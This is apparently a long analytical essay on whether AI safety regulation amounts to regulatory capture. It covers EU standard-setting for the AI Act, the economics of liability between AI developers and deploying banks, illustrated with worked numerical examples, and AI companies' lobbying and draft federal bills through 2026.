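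One dispute was over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization. A Microsoft employee had edited it and was also the editor of the corresponding work in JTC 21. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American technology companies pushed hard for the EU to adopt it. The standard defines risk as risk to the organization, while the AI Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the standard's definition, the loan tool's vendor could have weighed the harm to rejected freelancers against its own profit.

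The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 agreed to go through it line by line and depart from it where necessary. The companies did not get the rule they wanted, but the dispute delayed the work by more than a year. Some participants suspected the delay was deliberate. The delay also left smaller companies waiting to learn what the law would require of them.

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings. The Commission replied that it had no documents showing the affiliations, because the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. It added that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal refers to it, so the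 public has no comparable right to see drafts and minutes.

The European Ombudsman, in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. In her decision of 25 November 2026, she said that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, was subjecting their work to meaningful review, and was working to increase civil society's participation. She also suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness. The decision is evidence against the claim that nobody supervises JTC 21. It does not settle whether the standards will favor industry, because the inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct and the committee had not finished its work.

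### Knowledge, participation and control

Defenders of industry's role point out that regulators need what companies know. A standard for testing a loan tool is likely to be useless if nobody who has built such a tool helps write it. The Commission makes this argument for JTC 21 and adds that companies are the main users of the standards. Wei and colleagues also consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable. One of their experts, a former congressional staffer, said the benefit is hard to separate from the danger. The staffer described a hearing where former officials hired by a cryptocurrency exchange gave Congress real expertise about cybercrime, mixed with points that suited the company.

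Taking part in JTC 21 is also different from controlling it. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. Seven Commission officials follow the committee as observers, and a review in February 2025 found problems in the drafts. However, the trade unions and the other three groups that the EU funds to represent social interests have no vote. The unions receive an average of €366,000 a year for standards work on all subjects, which would not pay for many experts.

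Much of the evidence for weak-rule capture describes attempts, and attempts often fail, as the push for ISO/IEC 42001 largely did. Critics can answer that the most successful influence leaves no evidence, because a company that sets the agenda can keep unwelcome proposals from being made at all. This is possible but very hard to disprove, since the same reasoning would let someone find capture in any country with a modest AI law.

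The EU standards are easier to judge because they can be compared with the Act. Carpenter suggested using a statute's stated purpose as a measure of the public interest, and the Commission did roughly this when it rejected ISO/IEC 42001. Critics could do the same with the finished standards. If a standard allowed vendors to ignore harms that the Act requires them to prevent, and the minutes showed that companies had insisted on this, the case for capture would be strong. Without the minutes, critics would have little proof of who had weakened the standard.

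A standard can also be both weak and a barrier to entry. Standards often prescribe steps rather than results. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, warned that a company could tick every box and "the harm may still be there". Suppose the standard for loan tools required forty documents but set no limit on wrongful rejections. A large vendor could assign the paperwork to a compliance department, while a five-person startup might give up. The large vendor's tool could meet the standard and still reject freelancers who would have repaid their loans.

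## Who should pay when an AI product fails: the two positions

Some AI products will fail whatever the standards require, and someone has to bear the loss. Critics who say that safety rules shift liability onto enterprise buyers usually assume that the developer or vendor should pay. If the buyer should pay instead, a rule that leaves the loss with the buyer may serve the public interest, and the charge of regulatory capture fails.

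### The case for making the buyer pay

The bank chooses to use a model on loan applications, while the developer of a general-purpose model may not know whether a customer is screening borrowers or writing recipes. The bank knows how many of its applicants are freelancers and how a wrong rejection would harm them. It can run the tool alongside its loan officers for a month before relying on it, send doubtful cases to a person, or decide not to use the tool at all. It also keeps the savings from employing fewer loan officers. If someone else paid for the tool's mistakes, the bank would have reason to let the tool make too many decisions, however careful the developer was.

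Sometimes the buyer's own design causes the harm. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a chatbot that a company builds on another developer's model. A user mentions a school shooting, then asks about a particular high school's map and local gun stores. The chatbot raises no alarm because the company removed its memory between turns and added no safeguards. The paper would hold the company responsible for the missing safeguards, and the developer for the model's basic capabilities and known failures.

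Developers can also argue that they could not foresee the harm. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that negligence law generally covers only foreseeable harm, and that a developer cannot predict which falsehood a model will produce from a new input. But the user cannot predict it either, and some scholars think a developer need only foresee that kind of failure. On that view, a developer that knows its model often misreads irregular income can foresee the harm without knowing which freelancers it will affect.

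The argument for buyer liability is strongest when the buyer is an expert. American courts often let a drug maker meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors, and the RISE Act, a bill in Congress, would apply similar reasoning to AI that professionals use.

### The case for making the developer pay

The bank can test the tool's answers, but it usually cannot inspect the training data or change the model. It can see when a borrower defaults, but when the tool wrongly rejects a freelancer, the bank never learns that she would have repaid the loan. A developer that can compare results from many customers is more likely to notice a pattern of wrongful rejections.

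One correction by the developer also reaches every customer. If 200 banks use the tool, a $400,000 correction costs $2,000 per bank, much less than each would pay to hire a reviewer.

A legal shield would weaken the developer's reason to make that correction. The developer would still worry about its reputation, but customers rarely complain about a defect they cannot see. The developer also cannot always blame the bank for relying on the tool too much. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that a manufacturer's duty of care already includes designing against reasonably foreseeable misuse. A developer can easily foresee that a busy bank will skip some of its checks.

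Both positions depend largely on who can prevent the harm at lower cost. This can differ from one failure to the next, which is a reason to distrust any rule that always makes the same firm pay.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Economists call the party that can prevent an accident most cheaply the "cheapest cost avoider", an idea that Manta's *Best Cost Avoider* attributes to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. Making that party pay gives it a reason to prevent the accidents that are worth preventing. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) proposed that courts ask which party is better placed to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them and to act on the answer, so that courts don't have to weigh those costs themselves.

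Suppose the bank buys the loan tool directly from the developer, and there is a 2 percent chance that the tool will cause rejected applicants to lose $1,000,000. The expected loss is $20,000. The developer can cut the chance to 0.5 percent by spending $8,000 on better training data. The bank can cut it to 1.5 percent by spending $4,000 on human review. If both spend the money, the chance falls to 0.4 percent.

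| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Developer | $8,000 | $5,000 | $13,000 |
| Bank | $4,000 | $15,000 | $19,000 |
| Both | $12,000 | $4,000 | $16,000 |

The developer is the cheapest cost avoider, although its care costs twice as much as the bank's. By spending $8,000, it prevents $15,000 of expected loss, while the bank would spend $4,000 to prevent only $5,000. Having both take care would be wasteful, because once the developer has acted, the bank's $4,000 would prevent only another $1,000 of expected loss.

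We assume for now that the applicants can recover their whole loss from whichever firm is liable, and that the two firms do not bargain over liability. If the bank is liable, the developer does nothing and the bank pays for human review, because $19,000 is less than $20,000. If the developer is liable, it improves the data and the total falls to $13,000.

Splitting the loss equally is worse than putting all of it on either party. The developer would have to spend $8,000 to reduce its half of the expected loss by $7,500, and the bank would have to spend $4,000 to reduce its half by $2,500. Neither therefore takes care, and the total is again $20,000. In this example, the developer acts only if it bears more than about 53 percent of the loss, and the bank only if it bears more than 80 percent.

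Now suppose that human review works much better and new training data much worse. The bank can cut the chance to 0.5 percent for $4,000, while the developer can cut it only to 1.5 percent for $8,000. Care by both still cuts it to 0.4 percent. The total is $9,000 if the bank takes care, $23,000 if the developer does, and $16,000 if both do. The bank is now the cheapest cost avoider, and the rules have quite different effects:

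| Rule | Original numbers | Changed numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm pays | Nobody takes care: $20,000 | Nobody takes care: $20,000 |
| Bank pays | Bank takes care: $19,000 | Bank takes care: $9,000 |
| Developer pays | Developer takes care: $13,000 | Nobody takes care: $20,000 |
| Each pays half | Nobody takes care: $20,000 | Bank takes care: $9,000 |
| A firm pays if it omits care that was worth taking | Developer takes care: $13,000 | Bank takes care: $9,000 |

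The last rule, negligence, gives the best result in both columns, but only if the court knows which care was worth taking. If a court wrongly demanded care from both firms under the original numbers, the bank would spend $4,000 to avoid an expected liability of $5,000, and the total would rise to $16,000. The applicants also get no compensation under negligence when both firms have done what the court requires.

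### When both parties should take care

Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, analyzes accidents that both sides can help prevent. In his example, a driver may hit a cyclist and cause a loss of 100. Taking care costs the cyclist 2 and the driver 3. The chance of an accident is 15 percent if neither takes care, 12 percent if only the cyclist does, 10 percent if only the driver does, and 6 percent if both do. The total cost of care and expected accident losses is lowest, at 11, when both take care.

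If the driver must pay for every accident, the cyclist expects full compensation and takes no care, so the total is 13. Under negligence, the driver takes care to avoid liability, and the cyclist takes care too because the cyclist then bears any loss. Strict liability works equally well if a careless cyclist loses the right to compensation. When an AI product harms the bank itself, for example by turning away good customers, the bank is in the cyclist's position.

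*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's analysis to AI supply chains and warns that a party with no exposure will invest too little in prevention. This is true of the cyclist but not of the bank under the original numbers, where human review isn't worth its cost once the developer has acted. A firm should be made to pay only if it can reduce the risk and its care is worth the cost when added to the other firm's.

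The same book says that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated this liability. Colorado has made a start. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports that the state's 2026 law divides liability between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases by relative fault, rather than automatically in half. Under this rule, a careless developer facing a careful bank would bear the whole loss, so the developer would spend $8,000 to avoid an expected loss of $20,000. Shavell shows that such a rule leads both sides to take the right amount of care if courts set the standards correctly. The exact division between two careless parties then matters little, because neither expects the other to be careless.

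Courts cannot judge every kind of care, though. Shavell's example is how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror. If no court can find out, a negligence rule gives the driver no reason to look more often. Strict liability does, because the driver pays for the accident either way. An AI developer makes thousands of choices about data and training that are similarly hard for a court to check. A bank's care can be hard to check too, since a court can confirm that a loan officer approved a rejection but not that she read the file. This is a reason to leave the remaining loss with the firm whose important precautions are harder to see. That firm is probably the developer if the model is flawed, and it is the bank if the review was inattentive.

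### Coase's objection

All of this assumes that the law decides who ends up paying, but the economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that private bargaining can undo the law's decision. In one of his examples, a cattle-raiser's animals stray and destroy a neighbor's crops. As *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost* explains, Coase showed that if bargaining cost nothing, the two would use their resources in the same way whether or not the cattle-raiser was liable.

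Under the original numbers, if the law makes the bank pay, the bank expects to spend $19,000 acting alone. If the developer improved the training data, the bank would expect to pay applicants only $5,000, so it would pay the developer up to $14,000 for work that costs $8,000. At a price of $11,000, each firm is $3,000 better off. If the law makes the developer pay, the developer improves the data anyway and charges more for the tool. The total expected cost is $13,000 in both cases, and a legal shield for developers would change only the price.

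Coase did not think that bargaining really costs nothing, and several obstacles are likely in AI.

**Hidden safety quality.** The bank may be unable to tell whether the developer improved the data. The developer could take the $11,000, skip the work and leave the risk at 2 percent, and a bank that suspects this will not pay. An indemnity can solve the problem without inspection, because a developer that must cover the losses has its own reason to prevent them. But a low liability cap would make that reason too weak. If the indemnity were capped at $300,000, improving the data would save the developer only 1.5 percent of that sum, or $4,500, and would still cost $8,000.

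A startup with only $300,000 to lose is in the same position, even if the law makes it liable for the whole loss, because it would rather risk bankruptcy than pay for the improvement. Two firms might even profit from a contract that left the loss with the one that could not pay it, because the applicants would then bear whatever that firm could not pay.

A buyer's weak bargaining power does less damage to safety than people often suppose. A developer that could dictate every term would still want the arrangement with the lowest total cost, because it could keep the whole $6,000 saving by raising its price. The bank would lose money, but the applicants would be no less safe. Safety suffers when negotiation costs more than it saves, as when special terms require $7,000 of legal work. It can also suffer when the bank has built its systems around the tool and cannot easily leave.

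*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models that last problem together with hidden quality. The vendor decides how much information to disclose and how much harm to prevent, and the buyer then decides how closely to monitor the product. A regulator can penalize the vendor only if disclosure or monitoring has produced evidence. In the model, the vendor discloses the minimum that buyers require. A buyer that cannot easily switch gains little from proving a fault, so it monitors less. The vendor is then less likely to face a penalty, so it prevents less harm.

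In Burnat and Davidson's example, the chance of harm starts at 60 percent. With high switching costs and no independent audits, the vendor reduces it only to 37 percent. Lower switching costs bring it to 27 percent, and adding strong independent audits brings it to zero. Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers for illustration, so the example doesn't measure how large the effects would be in a real market. In the model, liability for the harm itself would also make the vendor prevent more harm, even if it hid its records. The paper acknowledges that this is somewhat optimistic about courts, since even product liability requires proof of a defect.

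**Injured outsiders.** The rejected applicants are not party to the contract. If only half of the losses lead to successful claims, the two firms together expect to pay $10,000 when nobody takes care. Improving the data would cost them $8,000 and save them only $7,500, so they would rationally agree not to do it, however well they bargained. The total cost to everyone would remain $20,000.

This last obstacle is the most serious for a developer shield. If applicants can recover fully from a solvent bank, the bank has a strong reason to demand a safer model or an indemnity from the developer. But when applicants can't recover fully from the bank, the shield also stops them from suing the developer, and no contract between the two firms will fix that.

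### Models of developers and their customers

Lawmakers can require a minimum level of safety instead of relying on lawsuits. A simple version of the model in Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* shows why a weak minimum that applies only to the specialist firm can backfire.

The developer raises the model's safety to x, at a cost of x². The specialist, which adapts the model for one use, raises it further to y, at a cost of (y − x)². The product earns revenue of y, which the firms split equally:

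- Developer's profit: ½y − x²
- Specialist's profit: ½y − (y − x)²

Without regulation the developer chooses x = 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25. The product's safety is 0.5, and each firm earns 0.1875.

Suppose the law now requires the specialist to reach 0.49, just below the product's current safety level of 0.5. The developer can now contribute nothing to safety, because the specialist must reach 0.49 by itself or leave the market. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, while the specialist earns only 0.0049, which is still better than leaving. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, and the specialist loses nearly all of its profit. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this kind of effect, so safety can fall by as much as a quarter. The specialist's lost profit is the more striking result for the question of who bears the burden.

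Minimums for both firms can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25. A promise to meet those levels would not be enough, because once the developer had done its share, the specialist would earn more by adding only 0.25. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari suggest that this may help explain why some firms call for regulation. This motive is unrelated to keeping out rivals, but the model contains no rivals, so it cannot show which motive is more common.

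Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no backfiring. In his model one developer serves several competing businesses, which bear the cost of accidents and bargain with the developer over its fee. A business's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where k is the safety data the business collects itself and n is the developer's. The exponent ρ is less than 1 because the developer's data is less relevant to any one business. The term a covers costs that more safety data cannot reduce, b sets the size of those it can, and β determines how quickly they fall.

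In this model, a minimum below the level of safety that businesses already choose changes nothing, and a higher one never reduces total safety investment. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari prove that some weak minimum backfires however the firms share revenue, as long as each gets some, but the proof holds only under their assumptions. Backfiring is therefore not certain, but the possibility is a good reason for lawmakers to check what the developer will do when a rule binds only its customers.

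Tsoy's results give some support to both positions. Businesses invest heavily in safety, often more than would maximize the industry's profit, because each wants lower costs than its competitors. The developer may invest too little, because it has to share the savings with its customers. But its investment benefits all of them, and with enough customers it may invest so much that they invest nothing themselves.

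Tsoy also tests the effect of a law that moves part of the existing liability from the businesses to the developer. The developer raises its fee, and safety and profits stay the same, as Coase would expect. This holds even if the developer was investing too little to begin with, so bargaining can cancel out a legal rule without producing the right amount of care. Adding new liability, by contrast, gives the firms more reason to prevent accidents but leaves them less profit to spend on prevention. The first effect is larger when safety work can prevent most of the accidents.

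The result about moving liability depends on firms being able to bargain over the customer's safety work as well as the fee, and the model leaves out catastrophic risks. It still suggests a way to test the charge that developers have shifted liability onto buyers. If bargaining works as Coase described, a law that protects developers should also lower their prices. A buyer that took on more risk without a discount would have a much stronger complaint.

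## What AI developers have asked lawmakers for

A company that wanted safety rules to keep out competitors would back licensing and duties that also apply to smaller rivals. A company that wanted weak rules would back laws that require only disclosure, limits on developers' liability, and federal laws that override state ones (preemption). A company that sincerely feared its own technology would back rules that cost it money or slowed its work.

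These predictions overlap. A leading company could favor licensing because it fears competitors or because it fears a catastrophe, and a sincere company might settle for a disclosure law because nothing stronger can pass. The alternatives at the time therefore matter. Backing a disclosure law strengthens regulation when the alternative is no law, but weakens it when a stricter bill is close to passing. Private requests are better evidence than public ones, since a company can gain goodwill from a speech even if nobody acts on it.

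### Licensing in Washington, lighter rules in Brussels

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke those licenses. He also asked for safety standards and independent audits. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, endorsed licensing the same month.

The licensing proposal looks like the entry control that Stigler thought every powerful industry would seek, but it was a possible barrier only at the frontier. Altman told the same senators that new laws should not slow down smaller companies, open-source models or researchers working at a smaller scale. A startup would have needed a license to try to overtake OpenAI, but not to build on OpenAI's model.

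OpenAI had already asked for something different in Europe. In a 2022 paper to EU officials drafting the AI Act, which TIME published in June 2023, the company argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. In the loan case, that position would leave the Act's heaviest duties with the vendor and the bank.

The final Act attaches its high-risk duties to uses such as credit scoring, and gives developers of general-purpose models a separate set of duties. OpenAI got much of what it wanted. However, other large companies had made similar requests, and it is reasonable to argue that a general model is not a loan tool until someone adapts it for that purpose. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is an attempt at influence followed by a favorable result, but nobody has shown that the attempt caused the result or that the result was against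 the public interest.

No American licensing law followed. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI had more serious competitors by then than in 2023, so if it wanted licensing as protection from them, it had more reason to ask for it. Altman's reversal suggests that protection was never his main reason for supporting licensing, or that he now expected the agency to hinder OpenAI too.

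### California and the EU code

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have exempted almost every startup. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup accelerator Y Combinator. In a letter to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle the safety of frontier models.

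The large developers were on the same side as investors in their would-be competitors, which is hard to reconcile with the barrier hypothesis. The hypothesis could still hold, because a company that wanted a barrier would also dislike a law that bound only itself and its peers. But such a company should then have asked California to cover smaller firms, and OpenAI did not do so in its letter.

In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support California's SB 1047 if the legislature amended it. The company wanted to drop a planned state agency, restrict the state's power to enforce the law before any harm had occurred, and let courts consider the quality of a company's safety plan when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, accepted many of the changes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's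 benefits likely outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

Critics say Anthropic watered the bill down, while defenders say the company turned a hopeless bill into one that might have become law. The amendments did weaken the text, but they weakened regulation only if the original could have become law, and the veto of the milder version suggests it could not.

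The companies split differently over the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | EU code (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Signed |
| Google | Opposed | Signed, while warning that it could slow AI in Europe |
| Meta | Opposed | Refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures beyond the Act |
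| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then gave qualified support | Signed |
| xAI | Its owner, Elon Musk, supported the bill | Signed only the chapter on safety and security |

Signing the code is weak evidence of support, because the Act binds developers whether or not they sign, and signing gives them a simpler way to satisfy the regulator. The companies that signed had also helped shape the code. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which both monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that model developers had attended dedicated workshops with the code's drafters, while other participants had to vote on one another's questions in an online tool.

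California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August, proposing that California treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already committed to both, so its proposal would have added almost no new obligations for it.

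Anthropic also endorsed a bill that would add little to its compliance work, since it already published most of what SB 53 demands. But *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply to a critic in which Amodei wrote that supporting the bill was "politically perilous" and that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. The political danger is easy to believe, because Sacks made his accusation of regulatory capture two weeks after Newsom signed the bill.

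### Preemption and the Illinois bills

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to exempt AI companies from state rules if they voluntarily cooperated with the federal government. That summer Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban, partly because he thought AI would change too much in that time. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he wanted a national transparency standard. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

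OpenAI's offer fits the weak-rule hypothesis better than any other request in these years because it would have replaced binding state laws with a promise. A better argument for preemption is that fifty sets of rules would burden a small developer more than a large one, but it supports replacing them with a single binding standard.

The companies split again in Illinois in 2026. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would shield frontier developers from some liability for catastrophic harm, and Anthropic opposed it. Amodei wrote in a June 2026 essay that Anthropic had helped pass a transparency bill in Illinois, SB 315, as well as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Of these proposals, SB 3444 comes closest to fitting the second charge against safety rules, that they shift losses away from developers. But it concerns catastrophic harm, so it would not affect a bank whose loan tool misreads irregular income.

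### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, according to federal disclosures. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent over $24 million, though much of that was on issues other than AI.

Election spending soon far exceeded these sums. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to candidates). It started with more than $100 million in commitments and sought one national AI policy in place of state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Also in August, Meta announced its own super PAC for California races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public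 First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

OpenAI founder Brockman and a major startup investor paid for the same campaign against the legislator who wrote a law that binds only large developers. Their spending weakens the claim that frontier developers as a group want strict rules to protect themselves, although the money was Brockman's and not OpenAI's. Anthropic's donation is harder to interpret, because a company could have reason to make it whether it wanted a barrier to entry or feared its own models.

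### Two federal proposals in June 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both published plans for a federal law in June 2026. OpenAI's blueprint included evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits, and a condition for selling to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that these requirements rely on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. A law could therefore look strict for years before it constrained anyone. That could suit a company that wanted delay, but almost any serious proposal for testing AI has the same problem.

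Amodei wrote that transparency was no longer enough and proposed modeling AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory technical testing. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's framework would require frontier developers to hire at least one qualified independent evaluator and would set penalties that are tied to global revenue and increase with repeated violations. The company also asked Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

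This public request was fairly close to what Altman had wanted in 2023. An aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy the aviation regulator before a new design may fly.

### The leaked Anthropic bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft is better evidence than any of the letters and essays, because it is legal text meant for a few congressional offices. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company's name does not appear in the 37-page draft. Parts of it were plainly unfinished, including a blank section for findings. But Anthropic confirmed the draft, and *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes its spokesperson as saying that it represented proposals the company had advocated since June.

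The draft defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the compute threshold in SB 53. It also included a $500 million revenue test and put its main duties on the biggest developers. These developers would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days, and pay outside evaluators to assess their models every 180 days.

If an evaluator concluded that a new model was about to help someone release a biological weapon, the evaluator would have 72 hours to tell the Department of Commerce. The department would have to petition a federal court in Washington, because it could not order the developer to withdraw the model. It would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or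 a model escaping its developer's control, so a loan tool that wrongly rejected every freelancer in the country would not qualify. If the court agreed, it could suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

Safety advocates were furious. They compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026) sets out their case in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

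Their first complaint was about the evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department but need no license and could certify themselves. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic had asked in June for a "qualified" evaluator, but the draft set no standard for who was qualified.

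The court test drew the most anger. A judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noticed that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would presumably consider that harm anyway, since Commerce would have to prove it to win, but listing only the harms of blocking the model would help the developer's lawyers.

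The test also reversed the approach used in aviation, which Amodei had praised in June. Under the draft, a developer could release a model without permission, and the government would have to prove that the model was dangerous.

Both bills would preempt state frontier laws such as SB 53 but not laws on matters such as child safety. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that it barred every federal agency except Commerce from suspending one. Calvin concluded that the draft probably made a court order restricting a frontier model harder to get than under existing law. Commerce could also never set standards for evaluators or safe models, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

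Hashim also credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, models that escape containment, and the risks of automating AI research. The draft also wasn't much of a barrier to entry, since it focused on large developers and let them buy cheap audits.

It did not protect developers from ordinary lawsuits. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said it preserved the states' common law on liability. States would also keep their laws on privacy, consumer protection and how companies use AI. They could still regulate the bank, but they could no longer require safety evaluations from the developer whose model the bank relied on. This would divide regulatory duties unevenly, though the rejected applicants and the bank could still sue the developer.

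Cimino answered the critics in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that preemption should be narrow, and that Anthropic would revise the text to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model. The damage threshold, he said, came from California law and might need to be reconsidered. He defended the court's role more firmly, writing that the power to halt a model was substantial and open to abuse, but that the bar for using it should not be so high that nobody ever could.

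Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thinks the government should take down a dangerous model first and argue about it afterwards, because some disasters would be irreversible. He adds that an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

Cimino's worry about abuse is serious. Anthropic had clashed with the Trump administration. Even Hashim, who thinks the draft puts the company's business interests first, describes the draft as the work of a company that a capricious executive branch had targeted. A developer can want strict rules without trusting the people who would enforce them. But a law written to restrain one administration would also restrain its successors, whatever their motives.

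Amodei soon conceded in his reply to Calvin that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. On December 7, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said that some congressional offices had requested the text, that his team had gone beyond its intended task, and that he had not read the draft.

This is hard to reconcile with what the company said in October, when its spokesperson presented the bill as Anthropic's policy and Cimino called it a translation of the June framework. If Amodei's account is right, the draft is much better evidence of the policy staff's views than of his. The difference hardly matters to a legislator, who receives the text from the staff.

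Anthropic may have affected a second bill that autumn. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing a safety bill, which her sources considered the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Newsquawk (2026) later relayed a report by Punchbowl, a Washington news outlet, that disagreements with Anthropic had put the bill on hold. Anthropic could have wanted a stronger bill or a weaker one, which would support opposite conclusions.

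### Amodei's November proposals

Amodei's second essay on pacing, published on November 30, moved away from the leaked draft. He proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in the companies. The law would also set a speed limit on using AI to build more capable AI, and pace frontier AI development as a whole.

On preemption, he now wrote that a federal bill should be "primarily" a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault, and that complying with safety legislation should not protect them from liability. This would rule out the safe harbor that critics of liability shifting fear, and it is the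 opposite of what OpenAI had supported in Illinois.

Anthropic took some steps without waiting for a law. It adopted a 14-day waiting period before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, and Amodei said the period could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also moved over 100 staff to safety work and delayed its next model until January. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial".

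These costs are real, but their size is hard to judge. The waiting period is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to impose. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading proves little, but investors apparently did not think the company was giving up much.

Support was stronger for the general idea than for the legislation. Altman and Musk had both responded favorably to the September essay, as Karpf noted, but that did not commit them to supporting a bill. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a cool response to the November proposals outside Anthropic.

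Sacks had been hostile throughout. In August he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driver's licenses. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. In September Sacks told the companies that they were free to slow down. The next day the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, similarly said that safety was the companies' responsibility (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Sacks responded to the November plan with the old charge of regulatory capture.

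Anthropic's delay is a partial answer to the September challenge, because the company did slow down without asking anyone. It does not address the charge of capture, which concerns the law Amodei wants for everybody else. That law would also bind Anthropic, which relies heavily on its own models for research. It would give challengers just below the threshold time to catch up, but those just above it would have to wait like the leaders, with less revenue to sustain them.

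### Which explanation fits which company

Meta's actions all fit the weak-rule hypothesis. It opposed SB 1047, refused to sign the EU code and funded a super PAC. But it also published open-weight models, which some safety rules would have made impossible to release, so it is hard to tell whether Meta wanted weak rules in general or objected to those rules in particular.

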